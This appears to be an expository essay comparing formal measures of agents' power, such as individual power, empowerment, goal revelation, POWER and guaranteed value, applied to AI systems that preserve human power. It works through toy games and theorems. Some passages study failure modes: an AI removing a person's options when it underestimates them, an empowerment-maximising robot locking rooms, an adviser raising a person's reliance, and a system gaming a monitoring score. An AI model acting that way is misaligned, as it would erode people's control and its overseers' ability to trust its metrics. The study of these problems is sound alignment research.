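The usual objection to counting options is that near-duplicates count in full. A commuter who can take the train or drive a blue car has two options, and so does one who can drive a blue car or a red one, though the second has hardly any choice about how to travel. The third axiom is responsible, because it makes no allowance for the fact that adding the red car to {train} gives the commuter a new way to travel, while adding it to {blue car} only gives them a new colour. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting "naive", and one can read their theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms. Thorstad's Dreamland raises the same problem.

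*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares counting options with rankings based on their range. For example, a thermostat with settings of 18, 19 and 20 degrees has more options than one with settings of 10 and 30, but a narrower range. Using ranges requires judging how far apart any two options are, which partly means judging which differences matter.

A count also leaves out who removed the missing options. Ryan (2012) points out in *Freedom* that taking the options as given ignores "negative freedoms", which concern interference by other people. To measure A's power over B, we have to compare B's counts after different moves by A.

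### Goals, capabilities and individual power

Counting options works badly when chance affects the results. Under Strike, the agent picks one of three outcomes to rule out, and under Raise, it picks one of three to favour. Both offer three choices, but the count doesn't measure how much each choice achieves.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) counts goals instead and weights each by the agent's chance of attaining it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure and derives most of it from axioms. Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to protect people's power without having to learn or guess what each person wants. In the gate example's notation, the AI system is A and a person is B.

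A goal here is a set of states, such as all states in which the door is open. B's capability for goal *g* in state *s*, written C(*s*, *g*), is 1 if *s* already belongs to *g*, and 0 if the process has ended outside *g*. Otherwise it is the discount factor γ times the expected capability at the next state. Capability is a discounted probability of success. If B needs two steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, then with γ = 0.9 the capability is 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648.

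The calculation assumes that B pursues *g*. A's policy stays the same whatever B's goal is, and the calculation averages over everyone else's possible goals.

The axioms only partly determine this definition. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, and it must be zero exactly when B cannot reach the goal. It must also be a continuous, increasing function of the possible capabilities one step later and satisfy an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory. These requirements give capability the form *F*(E[*f*(C′)]), where C′ is the capability at the next step and *F* and *f* are increasing functions. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest *F* and *f* that work, which they call a pragmatic choice.

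Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals B might have:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ, with one term for each goal *g*.

The axioms determine more of this formula.

| Axiom | What it forces |
| --- | --- |
| Goals' labels don't matter, power rises continuously with every capability, and a goal with equal capability in two situations doesn't affect their order | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
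| Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing | An unattainable goal contributes 0, and the same functions apply however many goals there are |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Each term grows faster and faster as capability rises |
| Discounting all capabilities equally doesn't change which situation gives more power | Each term is proportional to a power of the capability, with exponent ζ above 1 |
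| Power adds up across independent games whose goals combine | The outer function is a logarithm |

For the last axiom, suppose B can freely choose among four goals in one game and eight in another. B then has 4 × 8 = 32 combinations to choose from, and log₂ 32 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 8 = 2 + 3 = 5. When B can attain *k* goals for certain and has no chance of attaining any others, individual power is log₂ *k*. It therefore ranks such situations by the number of attainable goals, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms do.

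The axiom about moving capability is the most debatable. Heitzig and Potham defend it as a preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, counts as log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. But if A changes B's probabilities of attaining two goals from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.9, the sum of squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82, so B gains individual power. If B is equally likely to have either goal, it still succeeds half the time, so an average over goals would show no gain.

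Keeping A's policy independent of B's goal avoids the problem with Serve, where B got what it wanted without making a choice. If B has to tell A what it wants, telling A is one of B's actions, so it seems right to count the result as B's power.

### A person who makes mistakes

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Individual power instead uses a model of what B would actually do for each goal. In Heitzig and Potham's example, B sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise, it chooses an action with probability proportional to *e*^(β*v*), where *v* is the success it expects from that action, so it chooses uniformly at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large.

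This limits useful choice. If B wants one item from a menu of *k*, it picks that item with probability E/(E + *k* − 1), where E = *e*^β. Suppose E is 10 and ζ is 2.

| Number of items | Chance of picking the intended item | Individual power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 83% | 1.06 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.52 |

Nine items is the best number here. In general the optimum is close to (E − 1)/(ζ − 1).

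Mistakes can reverse the ranking by inclusion. If E is 3, B gets the outcome it wants with probability 60% after Open, which gives 0.11 bits. After Narrow, when B wants *x* or *y*, it gets the one it wants with probability 75%, which gives 0.17 bits. By this measure, A increases B's power by taking *z* away. The reversal occurs whenever B's chance of picking correctly from three outcomes is below about 63%. The reversal may be reasonable if the menu is confusing, but it depends on A's estimate of B's competence, and an A that underestimates B would have a reason to remove B's options.

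Allowing for mistakes can also justify caution, such as asking for confirmation before acting. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person can order a machine to do one of two things, but each command or confirmation has a 10% chance of going wrong. Each also takes one time step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the machine obeys the first command, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the confirmation conflicts with the command, the capability rises to 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, slightly less than asking once, because of the extra delay.

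The measure also depends on what B expects A to do. In the 2025 version, B expects A to take the worst action that A hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to reward commitments rather than for realism. They use it only to predict what B will do, then calculate B's chance of success from A's actual policy.

For example, suppose B has two unlabelled buttons. A will provide *x* if B presses the left one and *y* if B presses the right one, but has not committed to doing so. B expects the worst from both and presses one at random, so its capability is 1/2 for each outcome and its individual power is −1 bit. If A commits by labelling the buttons, a rational B can get either outcome, and B's individual power is 1 bit. B's reachable set is the same in both cases, so comparing reachable sets by inclusion would not distinguish them.

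### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that doesn't depend on goals. They treated an agent's actions as messages sent through a noisy channel, and what the agent later senses as the messages received. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) motivate the measure by pointing out that staying healthy, keeping up one's blood sugar, making money and becoming the leader of a gang all help an agent survive and preserve its ability to affect its surroundings.

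The definition uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a lottery with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. An even lottery over *k* outcomes has entropy log₂ *k*, and a certain outcome has entropy 0. Let *A* be the agent's action and *S*′ the state it later senses. The mutual information between them is

I(*A*; *S*′) = H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*),

where H(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the later state and H(*S*′ | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Empowerment is the highest value this can take over all probability distributions on the agent's actions. If we want to look several steps ahead, *A* is a sequence of actions.

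Empowerment measures potential influence, which the agent may never use. *Empowerment* (2013) emphasises that the action distribution that gives the maximum is different from the one the agent actually follows. The maximising distribution may require the agent to randomise over actions it would never want to take.

Taking the maximum solves part of the problem of duplicates. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, where 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks at random, its actions carry less than a tenth of a bit, because it nearly always produces the common effect. If it uses the unusual action half the time, they carry 1 bit, which is the correct figure for two distinguishable effects.

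Similar outcomes still count separately if the agent's sensors can tell them apart. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the sensor include only the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. With a sensor that can't detect colour, the blue car and the red one would count as the same outcome. But deciding what the sensor should leave out again requires a view about what matters.

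### The gate example in bits

This comparison of the two measures treats each outcome as one goal, uses ζ = 2 and no discounting, and assumes that B makes no mistakes. It includes Strike and Raise because they show another disagreement.

| Subtree | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Narrow | 1 | 1 |
| Raise | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| Strike | −0.415 | 0.585 |
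| Shut | −1.585 | 0 |

After Open, B can attain three goals and can produce three distinguishable outcomes, so both measures give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. After Narrow, both give log₂ 2 = 1.

After Shut, B's empowerment is 0 because knowing what B did doesn't reduce the 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. But each goal still comes about with probability 1/3, so B's individual power is log₂(3 × 1/9) = −1.585.

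The difference comes entirely from the exponent. With ζ = 1, individual power after Shut would be log₂(3 × 1/3) = 0. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a rational agent making a single choice, with each outcome as a goal, individual power is at least as great as the maximum of

I(*A*; *S*′) − (ζ − 1) H(*S*′ | *A*).

With ζ = 2, this subtracts all the uncertainty that remains after B acts. Influence is zero for Shut, so its score is 0 − 1.585 = −1.585, which reflects how random the outcome is.

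Heitzig and Potham consider this desirable because, they suggest, neither the person nor nature has any power when an outcome is fixed in advance, whereas nature has all the power when it is random. They choose ζ = 2 so that the score for nature's complete control is as far below zero as the score for B's complete control is above it.

The result is less attractive for measuring A's power over B. Suppose A replaces the random draw in Shut with the fixed outcome *x*. B still controls nothing, but its individual power rises from −1.585 bits to log₂ 1 = 0. Its empowerment is 0 in both cases.

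The negative score also depends on leaving out Heitzig and Potham's usual requirement that every state satisfy some goal. This requirement keeps individual power from falling below zero, but they too drop it when comparing their measure with empowerment. If we add a goal that B's present position already satisfies, Open, Narrow and Shut score 2, 1.585 and 0.415 bits. The order is unchanged, but B now loses 1.585 bits rather than 3.17 when A plays Shut instead of Open.

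Strike and Raise show that the choice of goals matters even more. Individual power ranks Raise above Strike because every goal in the table is a single outcome, which suits hard-to-please agents. Empowerment ranks Strike higher because ruling out an outcome leaves less uncertainty. Tarsney's Proposition 5 implies that each ranking gives the wrong prediction for some population of agents. If we also count "*x* or *y*", "*x* or *z*" and "*y* or *z*" as goals, individual power becomes 1.907 bits for Strike and 1.585 for Raise, which reverses the order. The list of goals plays much the same role as the prior in POWER.

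Broad goals also make the measure count luck as power again. If B gets *x* whatever it does, it satisfies three of the six goals and scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may be broader than others, or come in more variations. For decision trees, they suggest making each state its own goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the states.

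### From one agent's actions to another's states

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses empowerment to design computer-game opponents that try to leave the player with little influence. It also uses transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to what another agent later senses. Salge and Polani propose a similar quantity as one of three guides for a robot. The robot should preserve its own empowerment, preserve the human's, and let the human's actions influence what the robot does.

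In the gate example, A's transfer empowerment towards B depends on what we count as B's later state. If B sees which options A has left open, A's three moves have three distinguishable effects, so the transfer empowerment is 1.585 bits. Both figures change if we count only the final outcome.

| B's preferences | Result of Open | Result of Narrow | Result of Shut | Transfer empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
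| *x* best | *x* | *x* | Even lottery | 0.47 |
| *z* best, *x* second | *z* | *x* | Even lottery | 1.03 |

If B likes *x* best, Open and Narrow have the same effect, and Shut can also produce *x*, so an observer can infer little about A's action from the outcome. If B likes *z* best and *x* second, Open and Narrow alone give 1 bit. Shut adds almost nothing, because only *y* reveals that A played it. This version of the measure therefore requires a prediction of B's behaviour, though not knowledge of A's goals.

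Transfer empowerment covers a kind of influence that the other measures leave out, but it doesn't distinguish influence that restricts B from influence that doesn't. A radio presenter who chooses among 1,000 songs can have nearly 10 bits of transfer empowerment towards a listener, who remains free to do anything else. A jailer who can only lock or unlock a cell has at most 1 bit. To measure how much A can restrict B, we must compare B's empowerment after each of A's moves, which is 1.585 bits if A plays Open and 0 if A plays Shut.

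When A and B act at the same time, the effect of B's actions depends on what A is doing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the single-agent definition doesn't directly extend to this case. The simplest solution is to assume that A follows a fixed policy, so that A's behaviour becomes part of the noise in B's channel.

### A chain from individual power to empowerment

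*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) adopts this solution and connects the two measures through a third, called goal revelation. Suppose B has one of N goals, and an observer who considers them all equally likely watches the sequence of states. Goal revelation is the mutual information between B's goal and that sequence, or the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal. It can't exceed log₂ N.

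Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by B's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

The floor comes from imagining a simple way to guess B's goal. If no two goals can both come about, the observer can guess whichever goal did. This guess is right at least as often as B's average capability. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to an exponent of 1 or more can't increase it, so the guess is right with probability at least 2^I/N, where I is individual power. Let *e* be the corresponding limit on the probability of error, 1 − 2^I/N. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the observer's remaining uncertainty is at most

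*h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(N − 1),

where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. Subtracting this from log₂ N gives the floor. If *e* is greater than (N − 1)/N, the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero.

The next inequality holds because B's goal can affect the states only through B's actions. Since B may react to the states, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, which is the sum over all steps of how much B's actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next state, given all the earlier states. Empowerment is the highest directed information that any behaviour could produce, so B's actual behaviour can't produce more.

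In the gate example, suppose that the three outcomes are the goals and that, after Narrow, B picks *x* or *y* at random if it wants only *z*.

| Subtree | Floor | Goal revelation | B's actual behaviour | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Narrow | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| Shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four quantities agree when B can attain every goal, but they differ once A takes one away. If B always picks *x* when it wants *z*, goal revelation after Narrow is 0.918 bits, because *x* and *z* lead to the same behaviour and the observer can't tell them apart. Similarly, if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching B can reveal at most 1 bit about its goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish this loss from the loss that occurs when different behaviours lead to the same observable result.

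By Heitzig and Potham's inequality, individual power is also an upper limit on empowerment in a single choice where each outcome is a goal, B is rational and ζ = 1. To prove this, they add up the highest probability B can give each outcome. Individual power is log₂ *Z*, where *Z* is this total. Dividing each of the probabilities by *Z* gives a lottery *q*, and no action gives any outcome more than *Z* times its probability under *q*. The information in B's actions is at most their average divergence from *q*, which can't exceed log₂ *Z*. The argument doesn't apply when B can affect things that don't correspond to any goal.

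### Influence over things that no goal requires

The first failure case of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues uses this gap. A person stands in a hall with four rooms and has four possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. A board with seven switches has no bearing on these goals. The person has three steps to act. A robot can either unlock the rooms and freeze the switches, or lock the rooms and free the switches.

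| Robot's policy | Distinguishable courses of events | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Capability for each goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free the switches | 8³ = 512 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock the rooms | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

With the switches free, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 possibilities. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore locks the rooms. Adding more switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment as large as we like.

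The example is artificial, but an environment usually has far more details to influence than people have goals. People care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Restricting the sensor to the person's location would give the right answer here, but it requires knowing that the switches don't matter. If the person might enjoy flipping them, the list of goals is wrong, and so is the conclusion that the person has no power over anything they want.

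### An interface that gives the wrong results

Even information about goals doesn't show whether the person attains them. In the other failure case, a person has two possible goals, and an interface produces the chosen one with probability 0.9. Otherwise it fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. Suppose someone rewires the interface so that asking for one goal produces the other, and the person keeps using it as before.

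| Interface | Goal revelation (bits) | Capability for each goal | Floor (bits, with ζ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| Rewired | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer the person's goal from the result, so goal revelation is unchanged even though the person always fails. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that no function of goal revelation can guarantee a minimum capability.

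Empowerment doesn't detect the rewiring either, because the person's actions still have as many distinguishable effects as before. Inclusion also doesn't detect it, since a person who understood the new wiring could get everything they could before. Individual power falls to minus infinity only because the person in the model doesn't adapt. That seems realistic for the first few attempts, but a person who could see the results would probably learn to press the other button. As with the combination to a locked safe, whether the person has lost power depends on whether we count what they can do now or what they could do if they knew more.

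Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a floor that allows overlapping goals and that one could estimate from records of how people use a system. It needs the rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and the rate at which a goal picked at random would come about anyway. If these are *p* and *q*, goal revelation is at least

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

For example, with a success rate of 80% and a chance rate of 20%, the floor is 1.2 bits. The formula also gives a positive number when people succeed less often than chance, as with the rewired interface, so one has to check which rate is higher. Finding *p* also requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing, so the floor is harder to use than individual power when nobody knows what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score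 could make the score unreliable.

### How far the measures agree in random environments

To see what happens without such deliberate failures, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. The researchers drew the outcome probabilities for each action at random, with every possible set equally likely. The person always chose the action most likely to achieve the goal, and the exponent ζ was 1.

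The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, which is above empowerment, as Heitzig and Potham's inequality implies for this setting.

Five equally likely goals have 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so observers would have learned only about a fifth of that information. Most of the rest, 1.687 bits, was lost because chance made different behaviours hard to tell apart. Another 0.138 bits were lost because different goals led to the same action, which happened in about a third of the states.

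The researchers then used Kendall's τ to compare how the measures ranked the 50 states in each environment. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite order. The floor rises with individual power in these environments, so both rank the states in the same order.

| Measures compared | Average τ | Same state ranked highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
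| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | Not reported |

Two random rankings of 50 states would agree on the highest state only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest by comparing it to a coin flip. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and was in the top tenth in 88.2% of environments.

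Agreement between empowerment and goal revelation was weaker in larger environments. The average τ fell from 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions. Agreement was stronger when each action tended to lead to one particular outcome.

The measures would probably agree less in other settings than they did here. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no irrelevant switches, and the person always knew which action worked best, so there was no rewired interface. With ζ = 1, individual power also did not penalize unreliable outcomes, which is why it disagreed with empowerment at Shut.

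## What an agent can reach when another agent keeps moving

In the gate example, B has a definite reachable set only because A never moves again. If A moved again, the resulting lottery would depend on A's strategy as well as B's. Oberman points out that when a person partly follows an adviser, the set of futures the person can bring about is undefined until we specify what the adviser will say.

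A small matching game shows how much can depend on A. A and B each choose heads or tails at the same time. The outcome is *x* if they match and *y* if they don't. If A plays heads with probability *p* and B plays heads with probability *q*, the probability of *x* is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

By varying *q*, B can give *x* any probability between *p* and 1 − *p*. If A always plays heads, B can make either outcome certain. If A plays heads 70% of the time, B can only give *x* a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If A tosses a fair coin, *x* has probability 1/2 whatever B does, so B's reachable set is a single lottery. The rules and B's available moves are the same in all three cases.

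To measure B's power, we therefore need an assumption about A, as we did about the airline clerk. We can take A's strategy as given, allow for the worst A could do, or work out A's strategy from A's goals.

### Taking the other agent as it is

Tarsney illustrates the first approach with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Given how the others are actually disposed to behave, each friend can bring about any outcome with certainty, so each of them has absolute power at the same time.

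This result depends on holding fixed the others' dispositions (how they would respond), not just what they actually say. If everyone else has voted for mushrooms and peppers and we hold those votes fixed, a single diner can't change the outcome. The diners also can't all use their power at once, because if two insist on different toppings, at most one can get their way. And a diner who wrongly expects an argument may never find out that the others would have given in.

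B has power over the outcome only if different strategies of B's lead to different outcomes, so B doesn't always gain power when A responds to its moves. In the matching game, if A waits for B's move and copies it, the outcome is *x* whatever B does. If A ignores B and always plays heads, B has full control, provided B knows A's strategy.

Economists use similar sets to study cooperation. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), each group of players has a set of alternatives it can choose from, given how the others behave, and this set can depend on which outcome everyone expects. If A and B each expect the other to play heads, B can choose between *x* and *y*.

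Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends Turner and colleagues' POWER in the same way. Alex Turner supervised the work. In the extended model, each player first draws a type, which determines the player's rewards, and the players then act simultaneously. A strategy profile σ specifies how every player acts for each type. B's POWER is

POWER(B, σ) = E[max over B's actions of B's expected reward],

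where E averages over B's types, and the expected reward assumes that everyone else follows σ. B's own strategy in σ drops out, because the formula replaces it with the best action for each type. So B can't raise its own POWER by playing better.

In the matching game, suppose B is equally likely to want *x* or *y*, and getting the outcome it wants is worth 1. B's POWER is then the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. It is 1 if A always plays heads and 1/2 if A tosses a fair coin.

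As with Serve, the formula also assigns power to B when A gives B what it wants. A can do this because the players' types may be correlated, so A may be able to infer B's type from its own.

Stavrianos illustrates the range of possible assumptions with a team project, where your teammates might at best ask what you want and carry out your orders, and at worst sabotage whatever you try. In a comment on Stavrianos's post, Turner writes that he first thought power might be the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts, but that this "wasn't quite right". He argues by analogy with a Markov decision process, where an agent's situation is the current state and POWER measures how well the agent could do from there. In a game, the agent's situation is what the other players are doing, so we should measure how well the agent could do given their strategies.

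The analogy explains the definition, but it doesn't show that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure. A reader replied that Turner's original idea had an advantage because it didn't require inferring the other players' actual strategies, which is a hard problem. The definition is most useful when we have watched A long enough to know its habits and those habits are unlikely to change once B starts to rely on them.

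### What an agent can force

If we don't know A's strategy, we can ask what B can bring about whatever A does. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg do this for committees in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982). An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each group of players can force. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives a current version of the definition, in which a group can force a set if it has one joint strategy that leads to an outcome in the set against every strategy of the other players. A group that can force a set can therefore also force any set that contains it.

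This definition does not refer to preferences. It also allows for power that falls well short of choosing an outcome. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, gives the example of young Israelis who have the right to work. Each can choose a profession, but their incomes also depend on competition with others who chose the same one, so the choice narrows the possible results without determining which one occurs.

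In the matching game, B can force only the set {*x*, *y*}, which contains every possible outcome. Neither of B's moves guarantees *x*, because heads leads to *y* if A plays tails, and tails leads to *y* if A plays heads. Yet for every move A could make, B has a move that would produce *x*. Game theorists call B α-effective for *x* if a single strategy of B's produces *x* against every strategy of A's, and β-effective for *x* if, for each strategy of A's, B has some strategy that produces *x*. B is β-effective for both *x* and *y*, but α-effective for neither.

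If B sees A's move before choosing its own, it can match its reply to that move. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) describes a strategy for the second player as a function that assigns a reply to each of the first player's moves. B then has four strategies: always heads, always tails, copy A, and do the opposite of A. Copying A forces *x* and doing the opposite forces *y*, so B has gained absolute power even though its available moves are the same.

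Peleg uses the same structure to discuss rights. Two people each have the right to wear a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, neither can force their shirts to match. If the second person chooses after seeing the first one's shirt, the second can force a match or a mismatch. Both procedures let each person choose their own shirt, but the sequential one gives the second person a power that the right to choose a shirt doesn't include.

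α-effectiveness and β-effectiveness come apart only when some power belongs to nobody. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) uses the notion of a determined two-player game form. In such a game form, for every set of outcomes, either one player can force the set or the other can force its complement. If B can't force *x* in a determined game, A can force an outcome other than *x*, so B can't have an answer to every strategy of A's. The simultaneous matching game isn't determined, because B can't force *x* and A can't force *y*.

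Effectivity functions don't by themselves measure how much power someone has. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, Bervoets (2009) writes that he knew of no way to compare games in the literature on these functions. One of his rankings counts the outcomes that remain possible after a player chooses the option that leaves the fewest, and a lower count is better. The matching game scores 2 for B when the players move together and 1 when B moves second. But a game that always ends in *x* also scores 1, even though B has no influence over the outcome. Bervoets presents the ranking as a measure of predictability, which he thinks should be only one part of a measure of freedom in a social setting.

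We can also use inclusion to compare the sets that B can force. To apply this to the earlier examples, we treat chance as another player whose moves B can't foresee.

| Subtree | Sets of outcomes B can force |
| --- | --- |
| Open | All seven non-empty sets |
| Narrow | The six sets that contain *x* or *y* |
| Strike | The three pairs and the full set |
| Raise | Only the full set |
| Shut | Only the full set |

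Each row's list includes the one below it, so this comparison ranks every pair in the table, including Narrow and Shut. It can do so because it leaves out probabilities, such as the chance of *z* that B has after Shut but not after Narrow. Leaving them out also makes Raise and Shut rank as equal, although every B with any preferences does better with Raise.

### What an agent can guarantee

Guaranteed value puts the probabilities back. It is the most an agent can secure for a given utility function whatever the other agent does:

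W(*u*) = max over B's strategies of (min over A's strategies of B's expected utility).

In the matching game, let *x* have utility 1 and *y* utility 0. If B plays heads with probability *q*, it gets *x* with probability *q* when A plays heads and 1 − *q* when A plays tails. The lower of these numbers is highest when *q* is 1/2, so the highest probability of *x* that B can secure is 1/2, which it does by tossing a fair coin. This also secures *y* with probability 1/2, and in general W(*u*) is the average of the two utilities.

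| Assumption about A | Highest chance of *x* for a B that wants *x* | Highest chance of *y* for a B that wants *y* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always plays heads | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sees B's move and copies it | 1 | 0 |
| Could do anything, moves together with B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Could do anything, moves before B and B sees it | 1 | 1 |
| Could do anything, moves after seeing B's move | 0 | 0 |

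Seeing A's move raises B's guarantee from 1/2 to 1, but seeing only the probabilities with which A will move doesn't raise it, because A can choose its move with a fair coin. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that seeing the other player's probabilities doesn't raise a player's guarantee in any finite game between two players with opposed interests.

Oberman defines a person's power as the family of guaranteed values, one for each utility function. A person has at least as much power in one situation as in another if the guaranteed value is at least as high for every utility function. When the adviser has no influence, this comparison is the same as his comparison of sets of occupancy measures.

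In his model, the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε and otherwise follows a plan that doesn't depend on the advice. Suppose that in each round the person can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy one worth 0. The worst adviser always recommends the easy task, so the person can guarantee an expected 1 − ε per round.

Oberman proves that more influence never raises any guaranteed value if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. An adviser with an influence of 0.5 can imitate one with an influence of 0.3 by using the extra 0.2 to recommend whatever the person was about to do, so it can cause every harm the weaker adviser could. He also shows that when utilities lie between 0 and 1, an influence of ε lowers a guaranteed value by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 5, half of the greatest total the person could get.

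The definition treats ε as fixed, although in the rest of Oberman's model an adviser can increase it by sending messages that encourage the person's reliance. If each message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, two of them raise ε from 0 to 0.19. Today's guaranteed value leaves out this ability to increase ε, which is one of the most important things the adviser can do later, so it is not what the person can secure over a long relationship.

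### Power that the other agent never uses

Oberman describes assuming the worst about A as a normative choice. He links it to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997), on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if the interference never happens. A person whose adviser always recommends what they would have chosen anyway gets 1 per round, but their guarantee is still 1 − ε, because they would have no defence if the adviser changed.

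Suppose that in the gate example A plays Open but keeps a veto, so that after seeing B's pick, A may replace it with the even lottery. If A never uses the veto, B's reachable set is the full triangle. But the most B can guarantee is the average of its three utilities, which is what it gets after Shut. This is true for every utility function, so guaranteed value can't distinguish a closed gate from an open one with a veto that A never uses. B's guarantee returns to the utility of its favourite outcome if a law or a binding contract removes A's veto, but not if A merely intends not to use it.

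Guaranteed value also treats another agent's choice differently from chance. If a fair coin decides between *x* and *y*, a B that wants *x* and a B that wants *y* each have a guaranteed value of 1/2. If A decides and B has no say, each has a guaranteed value of 0. No single strategy of A's could reduce both chances of success to 0, because they add up to 1 whatever A does. Each guaranteed value assumes the strategy that is worst for that particular goal, so the values taken together can describe B's position as worse than any single strategy of A's could make it.

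A more serious objection is that nearly everyone could be harmed by someone. A stranger on a railway platform could push you onto the tracks, for example. If we count every physically possible strategy, most people can guarantee themselves very little. Suppose a passer-by, C, could always impose B's worst outcome. Then B's guaranteed value is the utility of that outcome whether A plays Open, Narrow or Shut, so A seems to have no power over B.

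To avoid this, we have to exclude some of what others could do. Peleg considers only legal strategies. In his example, someone with a duty to support his family can't do so by stealing if theft is forbidden, and Peleg assumes that groups can't break the law either. Excluding C's crime restores the difference between A's moves, but only by assuming that people obey the law. If we instead give the crime a small probability, we are again estimating C's dispositions. Worst-case reasoning works best when we have a clear reason to treat one agent as unconstrained and the rest as predictable, as when an adviser's motives are unknown but the courts are reliable.

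### Assuming that the other agent pursues its goals

We could also predict A's strategy from its goals. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose A knows that B wants *x* in the matching game.

| What A wants | A's strategy in equilibrium | Chance of *x* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *y* | A fair coin | 1/2 |
| *x* | Heads, tails or a fair coin | 1, 1 or 1/2 |
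| Indifferent | Anything | Anything from 1/2 to 1 |

If A wants *y*, any bias in its play would help B, so A has to toss a fair coin, and the result agrees with the guaranteed value. If A wants *x*, as B does, the players may both play heads or both play tails. They may also both toss fair coins and get *x* only half the time, because neither can do better by changing only its own play. Knowing that their interests coincide doesn't tell us which of these equilibria they will reach.

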